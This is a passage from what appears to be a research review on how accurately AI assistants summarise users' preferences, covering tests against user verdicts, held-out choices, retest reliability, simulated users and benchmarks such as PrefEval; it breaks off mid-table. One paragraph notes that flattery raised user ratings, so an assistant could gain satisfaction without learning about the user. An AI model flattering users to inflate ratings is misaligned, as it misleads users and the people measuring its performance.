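The study doesn't report how many of the 332 requests people would have made unprompted, so it doesn't show what share of preferences normally go unspoken. Some of the preferences may not have existed until the researchers asked. The study does suggest why users keep quiet. Some participants didn't think of changing an interface that looked finished, and one found that seeing it made alternatives harder to imagine. Others knew what they wanted but feared that the system would change more than they had asked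 for, and one said he would therefore "just target big things".

An email draft that looks ready to send could discourage comments in the same way, though perhaps less strongly, since one participant found plain text less constraining than elaborate graphics. If the email user also comments only on big things, they will mention length and tone repeatedly but may never mention the greeting, even if they retype it every time.

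## What can a preference summary be checked against?

Nobody has a complete list of what the email user wants, so a tester can't check the summary against one. For example, the greeting the user retypes every time may not appear in any record of their preferences. The tester has to use a substitute, such as the user's opinion of the summary, choices the assistant hasn't seen, satisfaction with later replies, or a simulated user with invented preferences. All of these can make a poor summary look good, and most can also make a good one look poor.

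### The user's own verdict

The simplest check is to ask users whether the summary is right, but people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. In a classroom demonstration published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what they believed were individual personality sketches based on a test they had taken. They had all received the same text, much of it copied from an astrology book, and on average they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. Users of AI assistants would probably rate a summary like "prefers clear, concise answers but appreciates detail when it matters" just as highly.

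Acceptance therefore means little without a comparison. If 90 of 100 users accept their own summary and 80 accept one written for somebody else, the specific content accounts for only ten of the 90. A tester can show each user their own summary and a decoy written for another person, both unlabeled, and count how often users pick their own. A study of music listeners, covered in the next section, used decoy profiles in a similar way. The decoy should describe someone fairly similar to the user, because if the email user rejected a summary written for a schoolchild, that would hardly show that "brief and informal" is right.

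In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people from 52 countries who had written down in 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. About two years later, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences. The researchers don't report showing anyone a stranger's statement, so we can't tell how many would have agreed with that too. Almost half (46.8%) edited their statement when given the chance, so people can endorse a description and still want to change it.

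Users may also endorse a summary while thinking of only some of the cases it covers. The email user could accept "brief and informal" because their last seven drafts were to colleagues. Asking "Should your next email to a client be brief and informal?" would expose the mistake.

### Choices the assistant hasn't seen

A tester can instead hide some of the user's choices and have the assistant predict them from the summary. A vague summary does badly on this test because it gives the assistant little information. But the hidden choices reflect habit and error as well as preference. The email user might choose the shorter draft because it came first or because they were late for a meeting. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, participants ranked four models shown in random positions. They ranked the model in the last position highest 28.6% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if position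 had no effect.

Behaviour can be even harder to interpret. Participants said they preferred the model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four models. An assistant that inferred preference from either behaviour would usually identify the wrong favourite.

Accuracy on held-out choices needs a baseline, because people share many preferences. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested digital twins, which are language models that imitate particular people. Each twin had its person's answers to over 500 questions. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the researchers compared their answers with the twins'. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, as a share of the answer scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point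 scale scores 83%. The twins averaged 74.8%, compared with 62.9% for random answers, 73.4% for a model given no information about the person, and 74.6% for a model given only 14 demographic facts.

The correlation between predicted and actual ratings across people is more revealing. Suppose 100 users rate the greeting "Hey!" and a program predicts each rating from that user's summary. The correlation shows whether the users predicted to like the greeting actually like it more than the others do. A program that predicts the same rating for everybody provides no information about individual differences, however small its average error. Peng and colleagues' twins had an average correlation of only 0.20. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly found that twins can reproduce average effects while providing little information about which individuals differ from the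 average.

Results are better when the hidden answers resemble the evidence. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each and had a language model predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The latest revision uses Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

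| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer among all participants | 59.3% |
| Short self-description written by the person | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People presumably agreed with the short descriptions they had written of themselves, but those descriptions predicted their answers no better than choosing the most common answer. The descriptions covered background, personality and demographics, which may have had little to do with many of the questions. A bullet-point summary of the interview scored 68.7%, almost as much as the full transcript, so length alone wasn't the problem. A summary can lose most of a person's wording and still keep the information that matters for a particular test.

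In the interviews, participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the answers to about four more in ten could be inferred from what they said. The interviews helped much less with predicting choices in economic games, where participants decided how to share or invest real money. Given the interview and survey answers, the model predicted these choices with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). As with emails to colleagues and clients, the tester has to decide which kinds of choice the summary should predict.

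### How often people repeat their own answers

Even a perfect summary can't predict every choice, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each participant completed three to five sessions, up to three days apart, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

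The upper figure is larger than it looks, because someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their own most frequent answer only about 35% of the time. Whichever answer came up more often would count as their usual one. Participants were least consistent when the patients' strengths and weaknesses were hard to weigh against each other. Choosing between two email drafts is probably easier and certainly less serious, so the rates may not apply there. But choices between drafts could also be inconsistent when the drafts' strengths and weaknesses are hard to compare.

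Keswani and colleagues trained models on each person's own choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent decision rules both changed a lot than for participants whose answers and rules were both stable. This doesn't necessarily mean the models had learned the less stable participants' preferences badly, because the answers used to score the predictions were also inconsistent.

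Some changes are systematic. For example, some participants came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them, perhaps because they were tired or because their views had become clearer. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, but people's reasons might. If a remark shows that the email user has changed their mind, a tester shouldn't treat the old choices as the correct answers.

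### The retest ceiling

The standard way to allow for inconsistent answers comes from classical test theory, which treats a measurement as a true value plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the variation in measurements that comes from true differences. Suppose users rate a set of drafts, and an assistant predicts the ratings from their summaries. If the errors in the predictions and the ratings are independent of each other and of the true values, they add nothing to the covariance between the two but increase the variance of both. The observed correlation is therefore

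$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_s R_u}$$

where $R_s$ is the reliability of the predictions from the summary and $R_u$ is the reliability of the user's ratings. Since $r_{\text{true}}$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R_s R_u}$. This is the retest ceiling.

For example, a reliability of 0.96 for the summary and 0.80 for the user gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.80}$, or 0.88. If the observed correlation is only 0.30, the estimated true correlation is 0.30 divided by 0.88, or 0.34, so noise can't be the main reason the correlation is low. Park and colleagues made the same correction for survey questions with ordered answers. The correlation between their best simulation and the participants rose from 0.64 to 0.74, so noise accounted for less than a third of the shortfall from a perfect correlation.

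The ceiling can fail if the errors aren't independent. Suppose the email user is in a bad mood one afternoon, complains about length, and gives long drafts low ratings. The mood would affect the summary and the test in the same way and raise the correlation between them. Collecting the statements and the ratings on different days would reduce this problem. The correction also doesn't fix consistent mistakes, such as the summary's error about clients.

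When accuracy is measured as a percentage, testers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. According to Peng and colleagues, this ratio was 85% in the first version of Park's study and 88% (72% divided by 81.72%) in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the study that first built the digital twins. For the current version of Park and colleagues' study, the ratio would be 92% (72.8% divided by 79.5%).

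These ratios make the results look better than they are. Always choosing the most common answer would already score 75% in Park and colleagues' study. A fairer measure is how far the model gets from that baseline to the retest figure:

$$\frac{72.8 - 59.3}{79.5 - 59.3} \approx 67\%$$

The retest figure isn't a true maximum for percentages either. Suppose the email user prefers the shorter of two drafts but, because of random slips, chooses it only 90% of the time. Two of their choices will match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%. An assistant that always predicts the shorter draft will be right 90% of the time, which is 110% of the retest figure.

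Reliability also depends on who is tested. Suppose random error in users' ratings has a variance of 0.25. If their true tastes have a variance of 1, the reliability is $1/1.25$, or 0.80. If the tester recruits only people with similar tastes, and the variance of true tastes falls to 0.25, the reliability drops to 0.50, even though the ratings contain no more random error than before.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates a related problem when a language model does the scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists. A common coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's marks and 0.523 for marks known to be correct, so it reflected almost nothing about the quality of the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient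 from 0.01 to 0.68.

Repeated mistakes can make a judge look more reliable. Haiku's reliability coefficient would have been about 0.47 if its errors had been independent, but they clustered within questions and answers, which raised it to 0.52. This kind of reliability differs from the agreement between repeated runs of a summariser, but either can be high when a model consistently makes the same mistake. Zhu recommends reporting the coefficient for correct labels alongside the one for the judge's labels, together with the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates. A tester who uses a language model to score preference summaries would therefore need some cases where users had given the correct answers.

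### Satisfaction with later replies

A company that runs an assistant may care most about whether a summary leads to better replies, and users' satisfaction with those replies is easy to measure. But satisfaction also depends on how well the assistant uses the summary. "Brief" might accurately describe how the email user wants to write to colleagues, and the assistant might still write drafts that leave out the date of the meeting.

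Kirk and colleagues' experiment shows how easily such a test can mix different effects together. Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which: a generic Llama model, one trained on everyone's pooled preferences, one trained on both those preferences and the participant's own past ratings, and a generic model with a description of the participant in its instructions. The description contained demographic facts and, for some participants, also a preference summary that GPT-4o had written from their earlier statements, conversations and ratings.

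After seeing one reply from each, participants picked the model with the description in 17.7% of trials and the generic model in 22.0%. The model with the description also wrote the shortest first replies, averaging 262 characters against the generic model's 306, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Once the researchers controlled for length, the disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The result also combines summaries with purely demographic descriptions and comes from fairly small models, so we can't use it to judge whether the summaries were accurate.

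At a given length, participants' ratings also rose with flattery, by 2.25 points out of 100 for each additional point on a ten-point sycophancy scale. An assistant could therefore raise satisfaction without learning anything about the user. The model that learned from a participant's own ratings scored only 1.46 points higher than the one trained on pooled preferences, so most of its advantage over the generic model came from preferences that participants shared.

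A cleaner test would compare replies of similar length from the same model when given the user's own summary, a similar user's summary and no summary. If the user preferred the replies based on their own summary, the tester could be more confident that the summary's content made the difference. If the user had no preference, the tester still would not know whether the summary was wrong or the model had failed to use it.

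### Simulated users

With a simulated user, the tester assigns the preferences and can therefore measure exactly how much of them a summary recovers, which would be impossible with the email user. This helps the tester find faults in a method. For example, CIPHER's whimsical description of a movie-review style is clearly wrong only because the researchers had assigned a different preference.

Such a test relies on the simulated user behaving like a person with the same preferences. Kirk and colleagues checked whether this holds by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the person's demographics, written preferences and values. In one version, the simulated user read the real participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models. The table compares their rankings with the participants' own, using Kendall's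 tau, which is the share of pairs of models ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

| Source of the ranking | Match with people's overall ranking (correlation) | Match with the individual's ranking (tau) | Same favourite as the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user reading the real conversations | 0.99 | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Simulated user holding its own conversations | 0.98 | 0.11 | 32.3% |
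| The same person's numerical ratings | not applicable | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| Chance | not applicable | 0 | 25% |

The simulated users reproduced the overall results almost perfectly but provided little information about individuals. A developer could reasonably use them to estimate which of two models people will prefer on average, but not to check whether a summary is right about a particular person. The human figure in the table doesn't come from a true retest, because participants gave the ratings and rankings in the same trial. They would probably agree less with themselves after two weeks, which would narrow the gap somewhat.

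Some of the simulated users' errors had nothing to do with preferences. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model listed first as the best 44.9% of the time and the one listed last only 7.2% of the time. Their messages also repeated more details from their profiles than people's messages did (3.62 compared with 1.36 on a ten-point scale) and were much less natural (2.27 compared with 7.28). The repetition makes their preferences unusually easy to infer, but a summariser that recovers them may simply be copying back the profile, and it would have far less to copy from a message like the email user's "shorter".

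GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced simulation methods exist. A newer simulator may behave more consistently, but that alone wouldn't make it more like a real user. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated people act in line with how they describe themselves. Each completed a personality questionnaire, chose what to do in 30 invented situations and answered 18 open questions. The researchers then compared the scores for six traits, such as assertiveness and curiosity.

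For 75 famous people and fictional characters, Zhang and colleagues also compared the results with ratings from an online community. When a simulator had only raw dialogue, its behaviour correlated with its own questionnaire at 0.65 to 0.78, depending on the model, but with the community's ratings at only 0.47 to 0.55. They give two possible reasons for the gap. The community ratings are crude, which lowers their correlation with anything else. The questionnaire and the behaviour also come from the same language model, which may raise the correlation between them.

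Consistency is still useful for detecting some failures. If a simulated user states a preference for short emails and then chooses long ones, a tester can't use it to evaluate summaries. But a simulator that always chooses short emails may be consistent only because it reduces a person to one simple rule. Zhang and colleagues report that descriptions extracted from conversations produced more consistent behaviour than raw dialogue, but note that the descriptions may have lost individual detail. They don't treat consistency as evidence that a simulator resembles a real person.

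### Is there always a preference to be right about?

All these standards assume that the user has a preference that a summary can get right. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form preferences while answering a question. In one well-known example, people compare two bets, one likely to win a small prize and the other unlikely to win a large one. Many people choose the likely win but put a higher price on the other bet. The summary "prefers the safer bet" would therefore look right to a tester who asked them only for choices and wrong to one who asked only for prices.

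Kirk and colleagues' participants were more consistent than that, but their ratings and rankings within the same trial still gave the same favourite model only 68.8% of the time. Some of the mismatch could be due to carelessness. Participants may also have found several models about equally good, in which case they had no strong preference for a summary to describe.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) examined how an assistant can help people form preferences. They asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to say what they wanted for ten features, including price, neckline and material. Nobody could state a preference on every feature without help. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after asking to see examples, and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The study counted any non-empty answer as a preference, so it doesn't show whether people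 would have said the same thing a week later or after seeing different examples.

The researchers built a shopping test called CoShop on this idea. An agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The target is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly, and the agent succeeds if the shopper picks it. The shopper can name some preferences when asked, but needs to see examples or hear an explanation before naming others.

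The best scores among the five models tested were 56% for clothes (by GPT-5.2), 46% for films and 20% for books. Learning the shopper's preferences was harder than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the shopper's full preferences, but only 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. In a typical conversation, none of the models explained a technical feature. Newer models have since replaced all five and may do better.

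CoShop only partly captures the idea that people construct preferences, because its shoppers have a fixed target from the start and gradually become aware of it. Saracay and colleagues also assume that a preference, once formed, never changes. If an assistant helps create a preference, a different set of examples might have led the same person to a different sweater, and neither choice would be wrong. A high score on CoShop shows that an agent can help uncover an existing preference, which is probably a more common task than helping to create one.

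Some preferences seem settled before anyone asks. Over the two years of Kirk and colleagues' study, the share of participants who used AI models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet most participants still endorsed what they had written at the start. Forer's result weakens this evidence, but Keswani and colleagues also found that participants gave their usual answer about 94% of the time on the easiest comparison. The email user who has written long, formal letters to clients for years probably had that preference before an assistant asked about it.

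A tester can check whether a preference is settled by asking about it in several ways and on different days. If the email user chooses formal drafts for clients, rates them highly and later asks for them, a summary can be checked against that preference. But if the user's answers about greetings keep changing with the examples shown, the most accurate description is probably "no fixed preference about greetings". A test that scores predictions against a single choice would give no credit for that description.

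## How accurate are preference summaries in practice?

A summary usually helps an assistant more than no information about the user, but it often lacks the preference that a particular request depends on. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have used real people to test personality scores based on interviews, music profiles based on listening, and product choices based on shopping histories, but the tests most similar to how an assistant's memory works all use invented users.

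### Scores that repeat but don't match the person

A language model can describe a person almost identically every time and still be mostly wrong. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) used interviews in which 518 US adults talked about their daily lives and recent good and bad experiences. In the same session, participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on ten descriptions, such as "is reserved". Three models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.3 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) predicted these ratings from the transcripts.

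To measure reliability, the researchers had a fourth model, GPT-4o Mini, score 50 participants three times, with the text in a different order each time. The table compares the agreement between those runs with the highest correlation between any of the other three models' scores and participants' own ratings.

| Description | Agreement across reruns (intraclass correlation) | Best correlation with self-rating |
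|---|---|---|
| Tends to be lazy | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Tends to find fault with others | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Is generally trusting | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Does a thorough job | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Is relaxed, handles stress well | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Is outgoing, sociable | 0.93 | −0.02 |

Of the ten descriptions, laziness had the highest correlation with people's self-ratings but the second-lowest reliability. Its correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in those ratings. Sociability scores were among the most repeatable, yet they had almost no correlation with how sociable people considered themselves. For the five broad personality traits that the questionnaire covers, reliability ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, but no correlation exceeded 0.25.

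The reliability figures are for the average of three runs. By the formula for averaging runs, a single run would have a reliability of only 0.34 to 0.82, depending on the description, and 0.50 for laziness. If GPT-4.1 Mini, which achieved the best correlation, also had a reliability of 0.50, and so did the questionnaire, correcting for the retest ceiling would raise that correlation from 0.27 to about 0.54. The correlations near zero would barely change, so noise explains only part of the problem. The paper words one description in two different ways, so the individual figures call for some caution, but for most descriptions the gap between reliability and validity is too wide for this to matter much.

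One of the study's measures overstates the models' accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the scores into low, moderate and high, most predictions, often more than 70%, were within one category of the right answer. But a program that rated everybody "moderate" would always be within one category. Cohen's kappa never reached 0.1 for any of the five traits, so the agreement was barely better than chance.

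More text improved accuracy only up to a point. With the first 100 words of a transcript, the correlations for most traits were below 0.06. With the first 1,000 words, the highest correlation was 0.22. The full transcripts, which averaged almost 3,000 words, did no better, so accuracy can level off while it is still very low.

These figures measure how well models infer personality, and they probably understate how well a model can summarise a user's preferences. The interviewers didn't ask about laziness or sociability, so the models had to infer them from stories about other things, whereas a user who calls a response "too long" states the problem directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that laziness was the easiest trait to predict because people often mention it outright, for example by saying that they procrastinate. The models were also fairly weak by current standards. Park and colleagues,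 using two-hour interviews, predicted people's survey answers far more accurately.

The gap between reliability and validity probably carries over. A tendency to treat a lack of evidence for a trait as evidence that the person lacks it may carry over too. About 400 participants gave themselves a 4 or 5 for having an active imagination, but GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama each gave those scores to fewer than 100 people. An interview about stress and coping gives people little chance to show imagination, and the instructions told the models to answer 3 when something was unclear. An assistant could make the same mistake by concluding that the email user doesn't care about greetings because they have never mentioned them.

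### Whether people recognise their own profiles

People can usually tell a profile based on their own behaviour from a stranger's, but their ratings also depend on which model wrote it. Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* with 64 employees of Deezer, a music streaming company. Three models each wrote one-paragraph profiles from lists of a participant's 15 top tracks over periods of 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, without any statements from the participant about their taste. Participants rated how well their 12 profiles, mixed with five written for other people, matched their taste on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

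Participants rated their own profiles higher than the decoys, so the profiles contained more than the flattery that Forer's students accepted. But the decoys came from randomly chosen users, so some were probably easy to reject.

Llama's profiles got higher average ratings than DeepSeek's or Gemini's. The difference between models was statistically significant but small. The reported statistics imply that the choice of model explained only about 1% of the variation in ratings, although the test appears to have included the decoys, which would make the effect look smaller.

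For individuals, the choice of model could matter much more. In one printed example, all three models received the same 15 tracks, and the listener rated Gemini's profile 7 and the other two 4 each. Gemini's profile mentioned that the listener seemed to use some music for sleep or relaxation. DeepSeek's left this out, and Llama's included an instrumental cover of a dance track among its examples of calming music.

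The length of the listening period made no significant difference to how well people recognised themselves in the profiles. Sguerra and colleagues also found that a person's top tracks changed less between longer periods than between shorter ones, so longer periods gave the models more stable evidence. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers measured the stability of the track lists and not of the profiles.

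A second test gave different results. The researchers used each profile to search for ten tracks that the person had played among 1,000 that they hadn't. Longer periods improved the results for DeepSeek's and Gemini's profiles, but not for Llama's. Part of the improvement may have occurred because the test tracks covered the whole year. Profiles that people rated highly led to only slightly better recommendations, and even that relation was inconsistent for DeepSeek's profiles. A company might therefore choose a different method depending on whether it judged its summaries by users' ratings or by their later choices.

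One participant reported listening to a lot of reggae but finding none in the profiles. Another complained that the profiles included genres matching a single track they had played often, but omitted genres they loved and seldom played. People with narrow tastes tended to rate their profiles higher, presumably because 15 tracks represent narrow tastes better.

### What a short summary leaves out

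An assistant can work from a summary much shorter than the original conversations without becoming noticeably less accurate on average. In *Do Personalized LLMs Need the Whole Conversation?*, Hayashi and Shin (2026) tested current models on 180 questions about invented users. Each question comes with a conversation history of about 157,000 characters, a new request and four possible replies, only one of which fits a preference the user revealed earlier. GPT-5.6-terra summarised each history to about 5% of its length without seeing the request. GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Opus 5.5 then chose a reply.

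| Information given to the model | GPT-5.6-terra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Summary, about 5% of the history | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Sentences most similar to the request, about 5% | 40.6% | 54.4% |
| Full history | 43.3% | 54.4% |
| Only the passage that reveals the preference | 58.9% | 70.0% |

The summary was as accurate as the full history for GPT-5.6-terra and 4.4 points less accurate for Claude. With only 180 questions, the true difference for Claude could plausibly be anywhere from 13 points worse to 4 points better. Retrieving sentences by their similarity to the request worked about as well as the summary. The only clear improvement came from giving the model only the relevant passage, which raised accuracy by 15.6 points over the full history for both models. An assistant can't do this in practice, because the passages came from the test's annotations,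 but the result shows that irrelevant history can reduce accuracy.

The averages don't show that summaries beat the full history only for preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user. For those preferences, both models were right 66.7% of the time with the summary, compared with 46.7% and 53.3% with the full history. For preferences that went against the stereotype, they were right 36.7% and 33.3% of the time with the summary, compared with 46.7% and 56.7% with the full history. With no information, both models got only 3.3% of these preferences right, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they guessed the stereotype by default. The summary often failed to correct that guess.

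In one example, a user preferred modern skincare products to traditional remedies, but the summary focused on the user's interest in art and didn't mention skincare. Both models recommended the wrong routine when given this summary, and the right one when retrieval supplied the user's remark about modern products. A summary written before the next request is known can easily omit a relevant remark that doesn't fit the general picture, such as the email user's first comment about a client. The pattern needs confirmation, because each group had only 30 questions and Hayashi and Shin looked at the groups only after seeing the main results.

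In another group of questions, where the user had asked the assistant to forget a preference, the summary scored 33.3 points lower than the full history for both models. Hayashi and Shin suggest that the summaries kept the preference but lost the request to forget it, though they didn't test this. If they are right, such a summary would look stable because it failed to change when it should have.

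As in the music study, scores depended on which model wrote the summary. Summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 10 to 12 points lower than those by GPT-5.6-terra, although they were also half as long. Hayashi and Shin ran each condition once, so their results don't show how much a second summary of the same history would have differed.

### Why extracted preferences may add little

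An accurate list of preferences may not be enough to predict a choice. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *APeB*, used records of 5,648 shopping sessions from an app that combines videos with a shop. In each session, a person searched for something, looked at many products and bought one within half an hour. A model received the person's first, usually vague search, some of their earlier activity and the products they had looked at (about 14 on average), and had to pick the one they bought. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

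In 500 of these sessions, the researchers replaced the raw history with explicit preferences that GPT-5.2 had extracted from it without seeing the products on offer. Accuracy rose from 23.2% to 24.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 22.9% to 24.8% for Qwen3, and stayed at about 25% for GPT-5.2. These differences could well be due to chance.

The raw history didn't help much either. Across the whole benchmark, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 23.8% to 25.6%, while replacing the person's first search with a later, more specific one raised it to 37.4%. A clear statement of what someone wanted at that moment therefore helped several times as much as 60 records of what they had done before. If that also holds for email, an instruction like "make this one formal" would help with a client's email more than most summaries could.

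Extracted preferences were much more useful in an easier test, where the model only had to distinguish the product a person bought from one they had viewed but not bought. They raised accuracy from 67% to 81%. In a related check, GPT-5.2 was right 70.8% of the time with the search alone, 68.1% with somebody else's history and 83.1% with the person's own, so the histories clearly contained information about the individual. Perhaps the preferences helped the model rule out some products but not choose between the last few.

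A low score on the harder test is weak evidence that the preferences were wrong. In a sample of 100 sessions, human judges identified the purchased product from the vague search only 34% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. Purchases also depend on which products the app displays and what is in stock, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and even a perfect summary of someone's taste wouldn't contain that information.

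### Wrong summaries and ignored ones

When an assistant writes a client email that is too breezy for the user, the summary may lack the right preference, or the assistant may have ignored it. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) largely removed the first possibility by having an invented user state the preference outright. Their test, PrefEval, then adds unrelated conversation and ends with a request for which a generic answer would probably violate the preference. For example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans.

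The researchers repeated the test with a reminder to take the user's preferences into account. The table shows how often four of the models followed the preference in requests about restaurants.

| Model | After 10 turns | After 10 turns, with reminder | After 300 turns | After 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
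| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

The reminder contained no information about the user, so GPT-4o's rise from 7% to 98% means that the conversation already contained everything it needed, but it usually didn't use it without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder was much less effective for every model in the table except o1-preview, so the others probably had trouble finding the preference among so much other text. All these models are now old. Placing a short summary next to the request should avoid most of that trouble, but the assistant might still not act on the summary.

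Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) invented 100 users who expressed their preferences in ways ranging from direct statements to hints spread over several conversations. They first checked whether a model could understand the hints. Given only the relevant conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite correctly answered about 95% to 97% of true-or-false questions about the implied preferences. With no conversation, it scored 54.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

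Models did worse when they had to write a full reply after a long history. A language model judged whether each reply showed awareness of the preference and whether its content matched it. Both scores fell as the history grew and as the preferences became less explicit. The decline was clearest for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and Guo and colleagues suggest that the other models seldom used preferences in the first place. Moving unrelated conversation to after the preference lowered the scores further, even at the same total length. Since Gemini could interpret almost all the hints in isolation, much of the difficulty probably lies in finding and applying preferences within a long history.

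PrefEval also distinguishes types of failure. A reply may attribute a false preference to the user, as the untrained POPI summariser did when it wrote that a child liked formal language. A reply may also state the correct preference and then contradict it, which means the assistant had the right information but misused it. If the reply doesn't mention any preference, the tester can't tell which problem occurred.

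Hayashi and Shin's results allow a rough estimate of how common each problem is. Suppose a summary contains the preference that a question depends on with probability $c$. If it does, assume the model is as accurate as it was with only the relevant passage ($A_e$). If it doesn't, assume the model is as accurate as it was with no information ($A_0$). Accuracy with the summary is then

$$A_s = c\,A_e + (1-c)\,A_0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{A_s - A_0}{A_e - A_0}$$

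For Claude, $c$ is $(50.0 - 21.7)/(70.0 - 21.7)$, or 59%. For GPT-5.6-terra, it is 60%. The assumptions are crude, but they can be checked against the retrieved sentences. The same formula gives 68% and 53% for those sentences, and when Hayashi and Shin searched the retrieved text directly, they found at least part of the relevant passage for 61% of the questions.

By this estimate, each model got about 32 of every 100 questions wrong because the summary lacked the preference. Claude got another 18 wrong, and GPT-5.6-terra another 25, even though the summary included the preference. Some of those errors may be due to faulty questions. Missing preferences were therefore the larger problem. But the test made preferences unusually hard to ignore, because its instructions told the model to pick the reply that best fitted the user. An assistant writing an email from scratch gets no such instruction,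 and PrefEval suggests it may ignore preferences much more often.

For the email user, a tester could replace the summary with the correct rule, "long and formal with clients", and ask for the same email again. If the new draft is right, the summary was the problem. If it is still breezy, the assistant isn't following the rule, and a better summary won't help, though another remark from the user might. Zhao and colleagues found that models followed preferences more often when the user had stated several in the same conversation, even conflicting ones, perhaps because this drew more attention to preferences in general. So replies can improve after a user repeats a complaint, even if the summary is no more accurate than before.

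### Stability and accuracy in the same people

A stable summary is probably most reliable about preferences that are typical of the user or come up often. It is least reliable about exceptions and changes of mind, and leaving these out makes a summary look more stable. If the email user's summary stays the same after a comment about a client, we can't tell from that alone whether the comment contained nothing new or the summariser missed what was new.

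None of these studies measured convergence and accuracy together for the same real users. Zhu and colleagues came close by comparing accuracy at three transcript lengths, but they measured reliability separately, with another model and only 50 of the participants. Sguerra and colleagues had the same people rate profiles based on four periods of listening, but didn't measure how much the profiles changed from one period to the next. Kim and colleagues examined both stability and prediction, but for only three people and without relying on free-text remarks.

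The missing study would save a user's summary after every remark, use each version to predict the same set of choices, and compare the predictions with the user's own choices. It could show whether accuracy keeps rising after the summary has settled, or levels off while the summary is still changing. For the email user, the set would have to include choices about drafts to clients.

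## Why can a preference model settle on the wrong answer?

A preference model can settle on the wrong answer for at least five reasons, and several can affect the same summary. Whether another statement from the user corrects the error depends on the cause. Almost all the measurements below come from choices, ratings or puzzles, not from free-text remarks.

### The model stops updating

An assistant may stop improving while it still has plenty to learn about a user's preferences. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this with flight bookings in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, an assistant saw three flights with different departure times, durations, numbers of stops and prices, and recommended one to a simulated user. The user then revealed which flight they preferred. For each of the four features, a user could strongly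 or weakly prefer high values, strongly or weakly prefer low values, or not care. That makes $5^4 = 625$ combinations, or 624 users after excluding the one with no preferences. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without revealing the answers.

With only 624 possible users, a program can calculate exactly what the evidence implies. Qiu and colleagues' program starts by giving each user the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have picked a different flight. It then recommends the flight that best fits the average of the remaining users' preferences. The table compares this program with language models and with people who played the assistant. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

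| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
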